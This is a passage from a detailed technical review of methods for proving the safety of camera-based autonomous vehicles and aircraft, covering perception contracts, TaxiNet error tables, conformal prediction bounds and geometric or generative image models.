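An estimate outside the contract's bounds violates the contract even if the aircraft lands safely. A direct count includes only unsafe landings, so the 410 violations don't affect it. It also requires only the landings to be independent, not the images within each landing.

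Mitra and colleagues write in their survey that simulations and field tests "do not provide guarantees, unlike formal verification", but their table of methods lists a statistical guarantee for one simulation-based method, statistical model checking. A perception contract also gives at most a statistical guarantee when the evidence for conformance is a sample of images. In the landing study, that guarantee is weaker than the one from the 30 landings.

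### Harmless violations

Defenders of contracts can object that this arithmetic treats every violation as a disaster, although most do no harm. The one-dimensional car, which settles within 0.3 of the centre if its vision errors never exceed 0.3, supports their objection. If one estimate is wrong by 1.7, almost six times the limit, the car moves to at most 1.0, the edge of the lane, and good estimates then bring it back towards the centre. But if the next estimate is also wrong by 1.7 in the same direction, a car at 1.0 moves to 1.35, outside the lane.

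How dangerous a violation is depends on its size and on how soon the next one follows, and the conformance rate measures neither. An engineer could prove, for example, that a vehicle tolerates one violation of limited size in every ten steps. Testers would then need sequences of images to show that violations seldom occur closer together than that.

Hsieh and colleagues expected vehicles to tolerate occasional errors of this kind, and the test landings support this, since none of the 410 violations led to an unsafe landing. Other systems tolerate errors less well. Miao and colleagues used contracts to correct the vision of a simulated cruise control while it was running. Their method failed to prevent a safety violation in 12 of 45 scenarios, which they suggest may be because estimates fell outside the bounds they had learned from data.

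Peper and colleagues, who include Mitra, estimate how often the vision system makes errors of each size in each bin of states, rather than labelling each estimate good or bad. A program then computes the lowest probability of a safe run that is consistent with those frequencies. A large error counts against the system only to the extent that it leads to an unsafe run. They conclude, with a stated confidence in the data, that a run is safe with at least a stated probability. The landing study also combines a confidence level with a rate, 99.9 per cent confidence in a 90 per cent rate, but its rate applies to individual images rather than whole runs.

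However, Peper and colleagues' model samples the environment anew at each step, which can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose a car crashes only if it misses an obstacle in five successive images, and it misses the obstacle in 10 per cent of images overall. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is 1 in 100,000. If they all come from the 10 per cent of runs in which fog hides the obstacle throughout, the car crashes in one run out of ten. Fog and low sun usually last for a whole landing or drive, so the second case is often more realistic.

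### What a contract is good for

A contract is more useful for finding bad conditions than for certifying good ones. In 30 random landings across the full lighting range, about one would be in the glare patch, and there is a 38 per cent chance that none would. Of 40,000 images with uniformly drawn lighting, about 1,300 would come from the patch. Testers can collect such images without a contract, but the contract specifies how large an error the proof can tolerate at each position. Hsieh and colleagues suggest using their conformance maps in the same way, to decide where to improve the vision system or the controller and where to restrict the vehicle's use. However, a low conformance rate on those maps can also result from the chosen invariant.

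Contracts also reduce the work of retesting a system after a change. Li and colleagues describe a contract as a specification for testing the vision components separately. If engineers retrain the network, they can check the new version against the old contract on new images. The proof remains valid because it doesn't depend on the network. With direct simulation, they would have to repeat all the landings. If they change the controller, they need a new proof, but they can reuse the recorded estimates as long as the aircraft stays in the region where those images were taken.

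Engineers can check a contract with images from piloted flights, without letting an unproven network land an aircraft. The pilot may fly a different path than the network would, so the images might miss the states that matter most.

A change in conditions can undermine direct simulation as much as contracts. Li and colleagues say their approach makes sense only if the distribution they sampled from stays the same when the system is in use. The 90.5 per cent figure from the 30 landings has the same limitation.

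### How a magazine reported the guarantee

The opening of Quanta Magazine's January 2024 article omits most of the papers' caveats. It says that Mitra and his colleagues can provide guarantees that testing alone cannot, and it credits them with proving safety for both lane tracking and landing. But Astorga and colleagues, including Mitra, had already called their own lane-keeping systems unsafe.

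The article is more careful further down. It says safety depends on keeping the vehicle within a range of uncertainty and on determining that range accurately enough, and it quotes Mitra as offering a "statistical guarantee" that a network meets its bounds. But just before the quotation, it says the team showed that a network's uncertainty can be proven numerically to lie within certain bounds. Hsieh and colleagues, however, had written that for their own network, a formal link between the real vision system and its substitute is "well beyond available verification techniques". In 2025, Peper and colleagues described perception contracts as assuming a bound on the vision system's accuracy.

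The next day, the university's news page shortened the Quanta Magazine article to the claim of proof and a line about landing drones on aircraft carriers, leaving out all the conditions. The researchers are partly responsible for such summaries, since Hsieh and colleagues make a similar claim in their introduction about the cells with high conformance rates.

The magazine explains the idea with a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 miles an hour, so a driver who keeps the reading at least 5 below the limit will never speed. This matches the proof, in which the bound always holds. In the test landings, though, the bound held for about 986 of every 1,000 readings, and nobody had established how far off the other 14 could be.

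## Taxiing aircraft and calibrated bounds: contracts that state probabilities

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that a contract can't be used to measure how safe a system is when its perception violates the contract.

Two other designs account for the probability of a vision error in the final claim. One puts the network's error rates into a probabilistic model of the vehicle and computes the chance of an accident. The other uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates an error bound to hold for a stated share of new cases, and then proves that the vehicle is safe whenever the bound holds.

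### TaxiNet and its table of errors

TaxiNet is the neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to it from a colour image of 360 by 200 pixels. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues tested TaxiNet on 11,108 images from Boeing and found an average error of 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

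They divided the taxiway into five lanes, each 3.2 metres wide, and the headings into three ranges: left, straight (within about 12 degrees of the line) and right. For each true lane and heading, they counted how often TaxiNet reported each possible answer. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. For heading, it gives these rates:

| True heading | Images | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
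|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,101 | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 7,035 | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 1,972 | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The researchers then replaced the camera and TaxiNet with random draws from these tables. At each move, the model draws an estimate using the probabilities for the aircraft's true lane and heading, a simple controller steers left, right or straight ahead, and the aircraft moves to a new lane or heading. PRISM, a program for analysing probabilistic models, computes the chance of a failure within a given number of moves.

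Their published model is small enough to work through by hand. The quickest way off the taxiway takes three moves:

1. The aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight. With a probability of 26.6 per cent the controller turns right, mostly because TaxiNet reads the heading as left.
2. The aircraft is now one lane to the right and pointing right, so it should turn left. With a probability of 19.9 per cent it goes straight on into the outermost lane.
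3. It should turn left again. With a probability of 17.2 per cent it goes straight on and leaves the taxiway.

Multiplying the three gives 0.9 per cent. The chance of leaving on the left within three moves is much lower, about 1 in 18,000. Over 29 moves, the model gives about a 21 per cent chance of leaving the taxiway and a 25 per cent chance of turning too far.

A real aircraft doesn't jump 3.2 metres sideways in one move, so these figures don't predict how one would behave. Watson and colleagues say that the error probabilities from their own, similar models should be treated with caution. But the method gives a probability for a whole run, which a conformance rate cannot give.

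Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a check on TaxiNet's internal values that rejects images the network is likely to misread. They derived its rules from a separate set of 5,554 images. About 82 per cent of the 11,108 test images passed, and on those TaxiNet read the heading correctly 76 per cent of the time, up from 70 per cent. In the model, the aircraft takes another image after each rejection and gives up after ten rejections in a row. With the check, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves falls to 0.4 per cent.

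### Uncertainty in the table

The rates in the table are estimated from samples, some of them small. Only 629 images show an aircraft in the rightmost lane. TaxiNet placed the aircraft on the centre line in 24 per cent of these, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence.

Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to carry such margins through to the final result, at confidence levels from 95 to 99 per cent. FACT could handle only three moves within a two-hour time limit, even after they removed every misreading that never occurred in the data and so treated them as impossible. In one shorter analysis that kept these misreadings, the intervals hardly changed.

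More images would narrow the margins, but they wouldn't remove the variation in a network's behaviour within a single cell, which Cleaveland and colleagues identify as a problem for models of this type. Headings of 0 and 11 degrees both count as straight, yet TaxiNet, with its average error of 8 degrees, should misread the second far more often. If an aircraft in use is near the edges of the cells more often than in the test images, the table understates the danger. Cleaveland and colleagues estimate how detection rates change within each cell and widen the intervals accordingly. In tests on simulated emergency braking, their models were conservative, while simpler ones were not.

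### Errors that last for several images

The multiplication in the three-move example assumes that TaxiNet's errors on successive images are independent once the aircraft's lane and heading are known. This assumption is doubtful when a shadow or low light lasts from one image to the next.

Watson and colleagues divided Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and built a separate table for each. TaxiNet read the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones. They then computed the chance of either kind of failure over 40 moves, for an aircraft that is at least 90 per cent likely to start on the centre line and pointing straight:

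| Light during the run | Worst-case chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn afresh at every move | 30.7% |

The last row pools all the images, as the 2023 study did. The accuracies imply that about 43 per cent of the images were bright. If 43 per cent of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average chance of failure would be at most 33 per cent, so redrawing the lighting within a run hardly changes the average here. But the pooled figure does not show that a dark run is 18 times as likely to fail as a bright one. It is far too pessimistic for an operator who taxis only in daylight and far too optimistic for one who taxis at dusk.

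Even these separate models draw each picture's error independently within the bright or dark condition. If a wet patch or a worn line causes TaxiNet to make errors on several pictures in a row, the three wrong commands are no longer independent. The chance of all three could then be as high as 17.2 per cent, the chance of the least likely one, instead of 0.9 per cent.

The assumption of independence matters even more for the check on TaxiNet's internal values, which rejects 17.9 per cent of pictures. If rejections are independent, the chance of ten in a row is about 1 in 30 million, and Păsăreanu and colleagues take this very small chance of giving up as a sign that the mechanism works. But a picture rejected because of glare will probably be followed by another with the same glare. In the extreme case, where a rejected first picture is always followed by nine more rejections, the aircraft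 would give up 17.9 per cent of the time.

Boeing's data might allow a direct test. In another 2023 paper, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu and colleagues write that TaxiNet's images come from simulation and naturally form sequences. One could therefore count how often one error follows another while the aircraft keeps the same lane and heading, and compare this with the overall error rate. If the test images come from sequences, they are also not the independent samples that the analysis assumes.

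### The weakest assumption on TaxiNet

That other paper computes the weakest assumption from the controller and the aircraft's dynamics alone. It starts with a model that allows any estimate and marks every state in which the aircraft has failed. It then works backwards and rules out each estimate after which the controller's command leads to failure. The aircraft is safe if and only if its vision system produces only the sequences of estimates that remain.

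With three lanes and three headings there are nine possible estimates. Suppose that the aircraft is in the right-hand lane and pointing right, so that any command except a left turn takes it off the taxiway or turns it too far. Three of the nine estimates make the controller turn left:

- right-hand lane, pointing right (the correct one)
- right-hand lane, pointing straight
- centre lane, pointing right

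The requirement therefore allows some errors because they are harmless. Boeing uses such requirements to help decide what its networks must do.

The proof that this requirement is sufficient is sound, but TaxiNet often fails to meet it. The error rates in the paper's appendix imply that the network gives one of the three harmless estimates for about 74 per cent of pictures taken in that position, and so violates the requirement in about one in four.

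The assumption is also compact. For three lanes, it has 7 states, while the model of the controller and aircraft has 99. For 101 lanes, it has 301 states and the model has 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds.

An aircraft in use doesn't know its true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues computed a second version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. This version can serve as a monitor that halts the system as soon as the estimates break the assumption. They used PRISM to confirm that the monitored aircraft never fails in the model. But the aircraft isn't guaranteed to reach the end of the taxiway, because the probability that the monitor halts it approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

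### Conformal prediction

A table of error rates needs a finite number of cells and a model of chance. Conformal prediction needs neither. In its standard form, split conformal prediction, researchers hold back some data that they did not use to train the network, measure the network's errors on them, and sort the errors by size. For n errors and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

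k = ⌈ (n + 1)(1 − α) ⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With 99 errors and a target of 95 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

If nothing distinguishes the next case from the 99 known ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are ordered from smallest to largest. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it is no larger than the bound. The argument does not depend on the shape of the error distribution or on how the network works.

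The 95 per cent is an average over possible calibration sets. If the 99 errors in a set happen to be unusually small, the bound will be too small, and about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers less than 90 per cent of new cases. Larger sets reduce this variation.

The size of the calibration set also limits the coverage. With n errors, the highest possible coverage is n/(n + 1), using the largest error as the bound. A target of 99.9 per cent therefore requires at least 999 errors.

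### Exchangeability and the choice of controller

Exchangeability means that nothing distinguishes the new case from the old ones. Formally, the joint probability of the errors must not depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors measured under one controller are generally not exchangeable with errors that occur under another.

Suppose engineers collect the 99 errors from a car that stays near the middle of its lane, where its vision is good. They then install a controller that cuts corners and often takes the car to the edge, where the errors are three times as large. The new errors will tend to rank near the top of the list, so the 95 per cent probability no longer applies. Using the bound to improve the controller can cause the same problem, because the improved controller visits different states from the one that produced the data. Geng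 and colleagues therefore require all their runs to come from the controller they analyse.

One way to allow for other controllers is to calibrate at fixed states instead of along runs. *Safe Perception-Based Control under Stochastic Sensor Uncertainty Using Conformal Prediction* (Yang, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to control with noisy sensors. A survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), describes a method that starts from a finite set of points chosen so that every point of interest is close to one of them. The method then extends the result to the points in between by assuming that the sensor readings and the estimates change continuously.

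If the vision error changed by at most half a metre for each metre the car moved, and every state were within 5 centimetres of a calibrated one, adding 2.5 centimetres to the bound would cover every state. The bound would then hold wherever a controller took the car, as long as the lighting and other conditions matched those of the calibration. The limit on how fast the error changes is hard to justify, because a small movement can bring a confusing object into view and make a neural network's output jump.

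### One score for each run

Geng and colleagues treat a whole run as one sample by scoring it with its largest vision error. If the 95th smallest score from 99 calibration runs is used as a bound, there is a 95 per cent probability that the largest error in the next run, and therefore every error in that run, will fall within it.

A program then computes the reachable set for a vehicle whose vision errors never exceed the bound. Geng and colleagues prove that a new run stays inside this set with a probability of at least 95 per cent. This is the same probability as in the calibration, with no reduction for the length of the run.

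This method gives a larger bound, because one bad image determines the score for its whole run. It also needs many runs, since each provides only one score. The 2026 study of aerial refuelling recorded seven runs, and seven scores can support a coverage of at most 87.5 per cent.

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into regions, each with its own bound, to keep the bounds from being too loose. For example, suppose the one-dimensional car's vision errors reach 0.5 when it is more than 0.6 from the centre, but only 0.1 when it is closer. With a single bound of 0.5, the proof can show only that the car settles to within about 0.5 of the centre. With two bounds, it can show that a car starting at 1 is within 0.5625 after three steps. The smaller bound then applies, so the car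 is within 0.34 at the next step and eventually within about 0.1.

The regions share the permitted failure rate. With five regions and a total of 5 per cent, each might get 1 per cent. Setting a bound at that rate takes at least 99 runs, and with exactly 99, the bound for each region is the largest error recorded there in any run. Geng and colleagues use a search program to choose the regions and their shares, aiming to keep the bounds small, especially early in a run and in the regions the vehicle visits most. The guarantee holds only if the final bounds come from runs that the search did not use, just as a fitted contract needs a fresh test set.

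The 2025 studies tested these bounds on two systems. The first is Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from an image. The second system, which Geng and colleagues added in December, is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner instead of a camera. In both, the reachable sets were significantly smaller than with an earlier method whose bounds vary with time instead of state.

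As with the test landings, the same runs could support a guarantee without a vision bound. An engineer could record the vehicle's greatest distance from its path in each of 99 runs and use the 95th smallest distance as the limit for the next run. Unlike that limit, the proof shows which region's vision errors make the reachable set large, and so where a better network would help most.

### Checking the model against a new environment

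Tables of error rates and conformal bounds both stop being valid if conditions change after calibration. Peper and colleagues try to measure whether conditions have changed. They collect new runs from the place where the system will operate and use Bayes' rule to compute, for each cell of states in their model, the probability that the true frequencies of vision errors in that place still lie within the model's ranges.

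All their data are simulated. For Mountain Car, they took 100 noisy images in each of 1,008 cells and report a guaranteed success rate of 99.9 per cent from two starting states. But in those states the car is already moving fast towards the goal and is at most about four steps away, whereas a normal run starts at rest in the valley.

Peper and colleagues tested the check for changed conditions on a simpler task, in which an agent moves towards a point whose position it estimates with random noise. In four sets of 1,000 runs under the original conditions, the confidence that the model still applied was between 65 and 78 per cent. In ten altered environments, it was zero. The alterations were severe enough to reduce the agent's success rate from 100 per cent to 50 or lower. They left out milder changes because they couldn't establish whether those environments were outside the model, so the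 experiment doesn't show how well the check detects a gradual loss of accuracy.

The confidence figures are also medians over the cells, so up to half of the cells may have lower values. Peper and colleagues chose the median so that cells with little data wouldn't drag the result down. But their theorem about new environments requires the model to be valid in every cell at once. If 100 cells each had a confidence of 78 per cent, and we treated them as independent, the probability that all of them were within range would be about 1 in 60 billion. A few cells slightly out of range may hardly affect safety, so judging safety by that number would be far too pessimistic. A median of 78 per cent is a useful alarm signal, but it can't replace the confidence level that the theorem requires.

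## Bounds derived from assumptions about how images are formed

A sample of vision errors covers only some states, so any claim about the states in between needs an assumption about how the image, or the error it causes, changes as the vehicle moves. The weakest such assumption is that the error changes gradually. Stronger assumptions use a geometric model of the camera and scene, or replace the camera with a trained image generator, so that a computer can prove properties that hold for every image the model can produce.

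Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) argue in *NNLander-VeriF* that substitutes for a vision system need formal guarantees. They object that existing ones, including the lane-keeping contracts of Hsieh and colleagues, have only been tested on samples.

### Errors that change gradually

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, start from the errors at the states where training images were taken. They treat the image as a fixed function of the state, so the light never changes. Let e(x) be the vision error at state x, and let x₀ be a state with a training image. The premise is that, within a certain radius of x₀, the error changes by at most S for each unit of distance:

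‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(x₀)‖ + S ‖x − x₀‖

If the network is wrong by 5 centimetres at x₀ and S is 0.5, its error 20 centimetres away is at most 15 centimetres. A finite list of measured errors therefore bounds the error at every state near one of them, which a conformance rate can't do.

Everything depends on S, and the researchers estimate it from more images. They sample densely around each training state, divide each change in error by the distance, and take the largest result, Ŝ. The steepest slope in a sample can't exceed the true maximum and will usually fall short of it, so they add a margin:

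S ≤ Ŝ (1 + ε/τ) + L ε/τ

Here ε is the largest distance from any state in the neighbourhood to a sampled one, and τ is a distance from x₀ beyond which the steepest slope is assumed to occur. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits the slope between any two states in the neighbourhood, not just between x₀ and another state.

The margin shrinks as the sample gets denser, but it also depends on L, which is unknown too and at least as large as S. If Ŝ is 0.5 and ε/τ is 0.1, the upper bound on S is 0.75 when L is 2 and 2.55 when L is 20. Bounding S therefore requires a value for L, and Dean and colleagues acknowledge that estimating L takes further smoothness assumptions. Dense sampling also requires many more images as the state gains dimensions. A grid with ten steps per radius needs about 100 images around each training state if the state has two dimensions, and a million if it has six, as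 in the landing study.

The bound holds only near the training data, so the controller has to keep the vehicle there. Suppose the one-dimensional car has training images only from the centre line, where the error is at most 0.05, and S is 0.5. At an offset y the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5|y|, so the next offset is at most 0.75|y| + 0.025. A car that starts on the centre line never gets more than 0.1 away from it, and its vision error never exceeds 0.1. If S were 1, the network could output an offset of zero at every position, in which case the car would never steer back.

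The general theorem has the same form. Let R be the largest training error, D the distance the vehicle would stray from the training states with perfect vision, and Φ the largest deviation that errors of size 1 can cause. If SΦ is below 1 and the vehicle stays within the radius where the premise holds, then

‖e‖ ≤ (S D + R) / (1 − S Φ)

(The paper prints D without the factor S, but its derivation produces it.) The designer can reduce Φ by choosing a less sensitive controller, but this slows tracking. For a certain class of systems, the researchers also prove that no looser limit on Φ would be enough.

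The tests used synthetic images of a blurry white circle, 64 by 64 pixels, and dashboard views of 800 by 600 pixels from CARLA, a driving simulator. In both cases the moving object followed a repeating path and had very simple dynamics, with independent motion in two directions. Over 200 runs, controllers designed with the theorem stayed near the training data, while standard ones drifted away until the vision failed. Plots of error against distance from the nearest training state looked consistent with a limited slope. One of the vision methods matches features between images and can fail abruptly, which would violate the assumption of a limited slope, but this does not seem to have happened with the robust controller.

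### Smoothness inside the controller and the planner

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the controller itself a safety reserve. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. An ordinary barrier controller accepts a command u only if h doesn't fall too fast, and the permitted rate drops to zero as the edge approaches. When the estimate may be wrong by ε, the controller has to satisfy a stricter condition:

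ḣ + α(h) ≥ ε (a + b ‖u‖)

The left side is the margin computed at the estimated state, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α(h) is the rate at which h is allowed to fall. The constants a and b limit how fast this margin can change between the estimated and true states. They come from the known equations of motion and h, not from the camera. A stronger command needs a larger reserve because its effect may differ more between the two states.

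The safety theorem takes ε as given. To connect it to data, the researchers assume an error model of the form

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ / √n

where n is the number of training images from states within a distance γ of x. The first term is a smoothness assumption again, and the second shrinks as more images average out the noise in their labels. If Lγ is 0.1, σ is 0.5 and the controller can tolerate an error of 0.2, it needs more than 25 images near that state. With a tolerance of 0.15 it needs more than 100. Engineers should therefore collect the most data where the controller is most sensitive. Dean and colleagues call the error model simplified and say that machine-learning theory seldom provides limits that hold at each individual point.

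The test used a simulated Segway watched by a fixed virtual camera. A regression trained on 800 labelled images estimated the Segway's position and tilt, and the robust controller was designed for an error bound of ε = 0.2. The Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier controller but stayed inside it under the robust one. The largest error in the robust controller's run was 0.201, so the run that illustrates the theorem slightly exceeded the assumed bound.

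Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, bring the error bound into route planning. Their planner accepts a route only if the vehicle, with its worst permitted errors, will stay clear of obstacles and inside the region covered by the training data. They offer three ways of bounding the vision error:

- a single limit for the whole region, which one bad spot can make very loose
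- a limit that grows with the distance from the planned route, using a slope constant
- the worst training error near the route plus a fixed margin, which depends on the slope constant and on how widely spaced the training data are

The constants are estimated from separate validation images with extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to the largest possible one. Each estimate exceeds the true constant with a user-chosen probability, but only in the limit of infinitely many samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives a weaker guarantee, bounding a rate instead of a maximum, but it holds for a finite sample. The planner's safety theorem assumes that all the constants are valid.

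One of the three test systems was a simulated car among five obstacles, with colour and depth images of 48 by 48 pixels. The network's 250,000 training images varied in three state variables and the positions of the five obstacles. Spread evenly over these eight dimensions, the images would form a grid with fewer than five values per variable, or about one position every 3 metres along the 13.5-metre course. Between grid points, the bound depends on the slope constant.

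Staying near the data helped the car follow its planned path. With the full method, the car's final distance from the path averaged 0.175 times its initial distance, compared with about 17 times when the planner ignored the limits of the trusted region.

### A given error bound

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, assume a bound rather than derive one. Their method, RoVer-CoRe, takes the estimate to be the true state plus an error within fixed limits. They say this loses no generality, because the limits can always be made wide enough to cover every error that will occur in use. That is true, but an engineer needs to know how large those errors will be before setting the limits.

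Given the limits, the method works backwards in time on a grid of states. For each state, it computes how close to failure the worst possible sequence of errors could bring the vehicle. When the controller is simple enough, the result is the true worst case, up to the grid's resolution, whereas many other programs give only a cautious overestimate.

For an aircraft taxiing by camera, Lin and colleagues set the error limits from a network's errors on test images from the X-Plane flight simulator. With limits wide enough to cover 99.68 per cent of those errors, they proved that the aircraft, from its starting state, would stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. With limits covering 99.7 per cent, the proof failed for the original controller but succeeded for other controller settings. Each computation took no more than two seconds.

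About 1 test error in 300 still lies outside the widest limits that passed. If the aircraft took one image a second and each had that chance of such an error, a 20-second run could have about a 6 per cent chance of containing one. A better worst-case calculation strengthens the correctness half of the argument but not the conformance half.

In a second case study, a rover drives between obstacles in the dark, and its position error is assumed to grow by 0.1 metres a second. The worst-case calculation found many unsafe states that 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state had missed, but it doesn't show whether a real camera would ever produce the sequences of errors that make those states unsafe.

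### A camera written as a neural network

Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid sampled errors by restricting what can appear in the camera's view. Their scene consists of two lines, the edges of a runway 40 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, each either on or off. A neural network maps this image directly to a pitch-rate command for the aircraft, with no intermediate estimate, so the bounds apply to commands.

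The camera is modelled as an ideal pinhole, so a point's position in the image is proportional to its sideways distance divided by its distance ahead. This division is a problem because the verification tools handle networks made of weighted sums and the function max(x, 0), known as ReLU. The researchers avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image, instead of in metres.

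In these coordinates, a line crosses the edge of a pixel if certain weighted sums have opposite signs. Two numbers a and b have opposite signs when |a + b| is less than |a| + |b|. For 3 and −5, these are 2 and 8, while for 3 and 5, both are 8. Since |x| is max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), a ReLU network can do this test exactly. Drawing both lines takes about 35,000 units. Their weights are calculated from the camera and the pixel grid, without training.

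Joining this network to the controller gives a single network that maps state to command. A verification tool can then bound the command for every state in a region, and thus for every image the camera model produces from those states. Păsăreanu and colleagues had calculated that enumerating images is infeasible, but this approach doesn't require it because a few numbers determine each image.

The published result covers much less than a landing. The researchers divided the states into 4,096 cubes and found that the aircraft meets the requirement if the command anywhere in a cube is within 1.1 radians a second of the command at the cube's centre. They report checking this for 100 random cubes and for cubes 1 to 500, at an average of 76 seconds each, and conclude that the network is safe. At that speed, checking all 4,096 cubes would take about three and a half days.

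The requirement was to avoid one unsafe condition, in which the aircraft is 800 metres along the runway axis and 200 metres up, with a pitch of 1 radian. The analysis covered the next 20 steps, which is two seconds or 50 metres of flight. The aircraft always pointed towards the runway, and there was no wind.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry list two limitations: their model has no image noise, and adding pixels requires more computation. A real camera image would also have to be reduced to two clean lines before the proof applied. The camera model leaves out this step, which snow, shadows and other markings would affect.

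### Moving cut-outs

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) handle larger images by treating the scene as a set of flat cut-outs. Acrobot, one of their three test systems, is a standard simulation of two linked arms. The first arm's cut-out rotates about a fixed point, and the second rotates by its own angle while moving with the end of the first. Given a range of angles, their program computes upper and lower limits on each pixel's value as linear functions of those movements. It then carries the limits through the controller and the equations of motion to get a set that contains every possible next state.

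The method works for colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, which contain over a hundred times as many numbers as the runway images. Computing the image limits took 26 seconds for Acrobot and about 4 seconds for a simple pendulum. The resulting sets were informative for several steps but widened with time, most noticeably for the second arm. Estornell and colleagues measured how loose the sets were by comparing them with simulated states, but they do not report a proof that any of the systems stays safe for a whole run.

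Each image in these simulations is a drawing of a few moving parts, so the image model fits well. The method could also account for changes in brightness and contrast, but the experiments varied only position. The researchers say that real scenes would need further guarantees about the gap between simulation and reality.

### An error bound computed for a known sign

A perception contract requires a bound on the estimate, which neither of these two studies provides. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) does provide one. In its setup, a camera views one flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign, and a network estimates the camera's position and orientation from a black-and-white image. As in the runway study, a network with fixed weights draws the ideal image for each pose.

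The researchers test the estimator on a grid of poses and record the largest error, ε. Now take any pose between the grid points, at most η from the nearest one. Its error has at most three parts: the distance to the grid pose, the error at the grid pose, and the change in the estimate between the two images. If the image changes at most A times as fast as the pose, and the estimate at most B times as fast as the image, the total is at most

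η + ε + A B η

The published bound replaces η with η + δ outside the error term, giving (η + δ)(A B + 1) + ε. The added δ accounts for pixelation, which can make slightly different poses produce the same image, so that no estimator can tell those poses apart. If η and δ are both 1 centimetre and ε is 3 centimetres, the bound is 9 centimetres when A B is 2 and 45 centimetres when A B is 20.

The 2019 study of gradual errors used the same kind of inequality, a measured error plus a slope times a distance, but here the slopes come from a known drawing procedure and a known network instead of a second sample. A black-and-white pixel flips abruptly, so the image has no slope in the ordinary sense, and the constant A must be defined to allow for jumps. The grid also needs many images, a million if each of the six pose variables takes ten values.

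The bound holds only under conditions on the scene:

- The whole object must be visible.
- Poses that give the same image must lie within δ of each other. A plain square sign looks the same after a quarter turn, for example, so the operating region has to exclude such orientations.
- The real image may differ from the ideal one by only a limited number of pixels.

For scenes with other objects in them, the researchers add a certified detector that finds the sign first.

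The limit on differing pixels now takes the place of conformance. It is hard to check in use because the ideal image depends on the true pose, which the system is trying to estimate. Santa Cruz and colleagues did go beyond simulation, using real images of a traffic sign from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel. They report that the estimates agreed with the certified bound.

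### Proofs over every image a generator can produce

A geometric model can render a sign or a runway edge, but not worn asphalt or haze, so in 2021 Katz and colleagues trained an image generator for aircraft taxiing. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe that work and develop the idea further in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*.

Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images. The generator's inputs were the aircraft's offset and heading and two numbers, called latents, that account for differences between images from the same state. The training images came from X-Plane, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. To make verification practical, the researchers trained a smaller network to imitate the generator, then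 joined it to a small network similar to TaxiNet and to the steering rule.

Write g(x, z) for the generated image at state x with latents z, and p for the perception network. For each state, the generator implies a set of estimates:

M(x) = { p(g(x, z)) : z in Z }

where Z is the permitted range of latents. This set has the form of a perception contract, but nobody fits it to observed errors. The proof covers all the latents together:

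1. Take a small cell of states and the whole of Z.
2. Compute limits on every image the generator can produce from them.
3. Carry those limits through the perception network and the controller to get a range of commands.
4. Use the equations of motion to get a set containing every possible next state, and repeat from there.

If this over-approximated reachable set avoids the unsafe states for the whole run, the cell is safe. Since the latents can take any value at each step, the proof covers a run with the worst light throughout. The probability models of TaxiNet handled such persistent errors poorly.

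### Emergency braking with a movable sun

A GAN's latents have no physical meaning, so readers can't tell which weather is covered by a proof for latents between −0.8 and 0.8, as in the taxiing study. Akinwande and colleagues replace them with measured quantities. Their colour image generator for a braking car has one latent, the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The generator, which they call a stochastic world model, has about 29,000 parameters and trains in half a minute.

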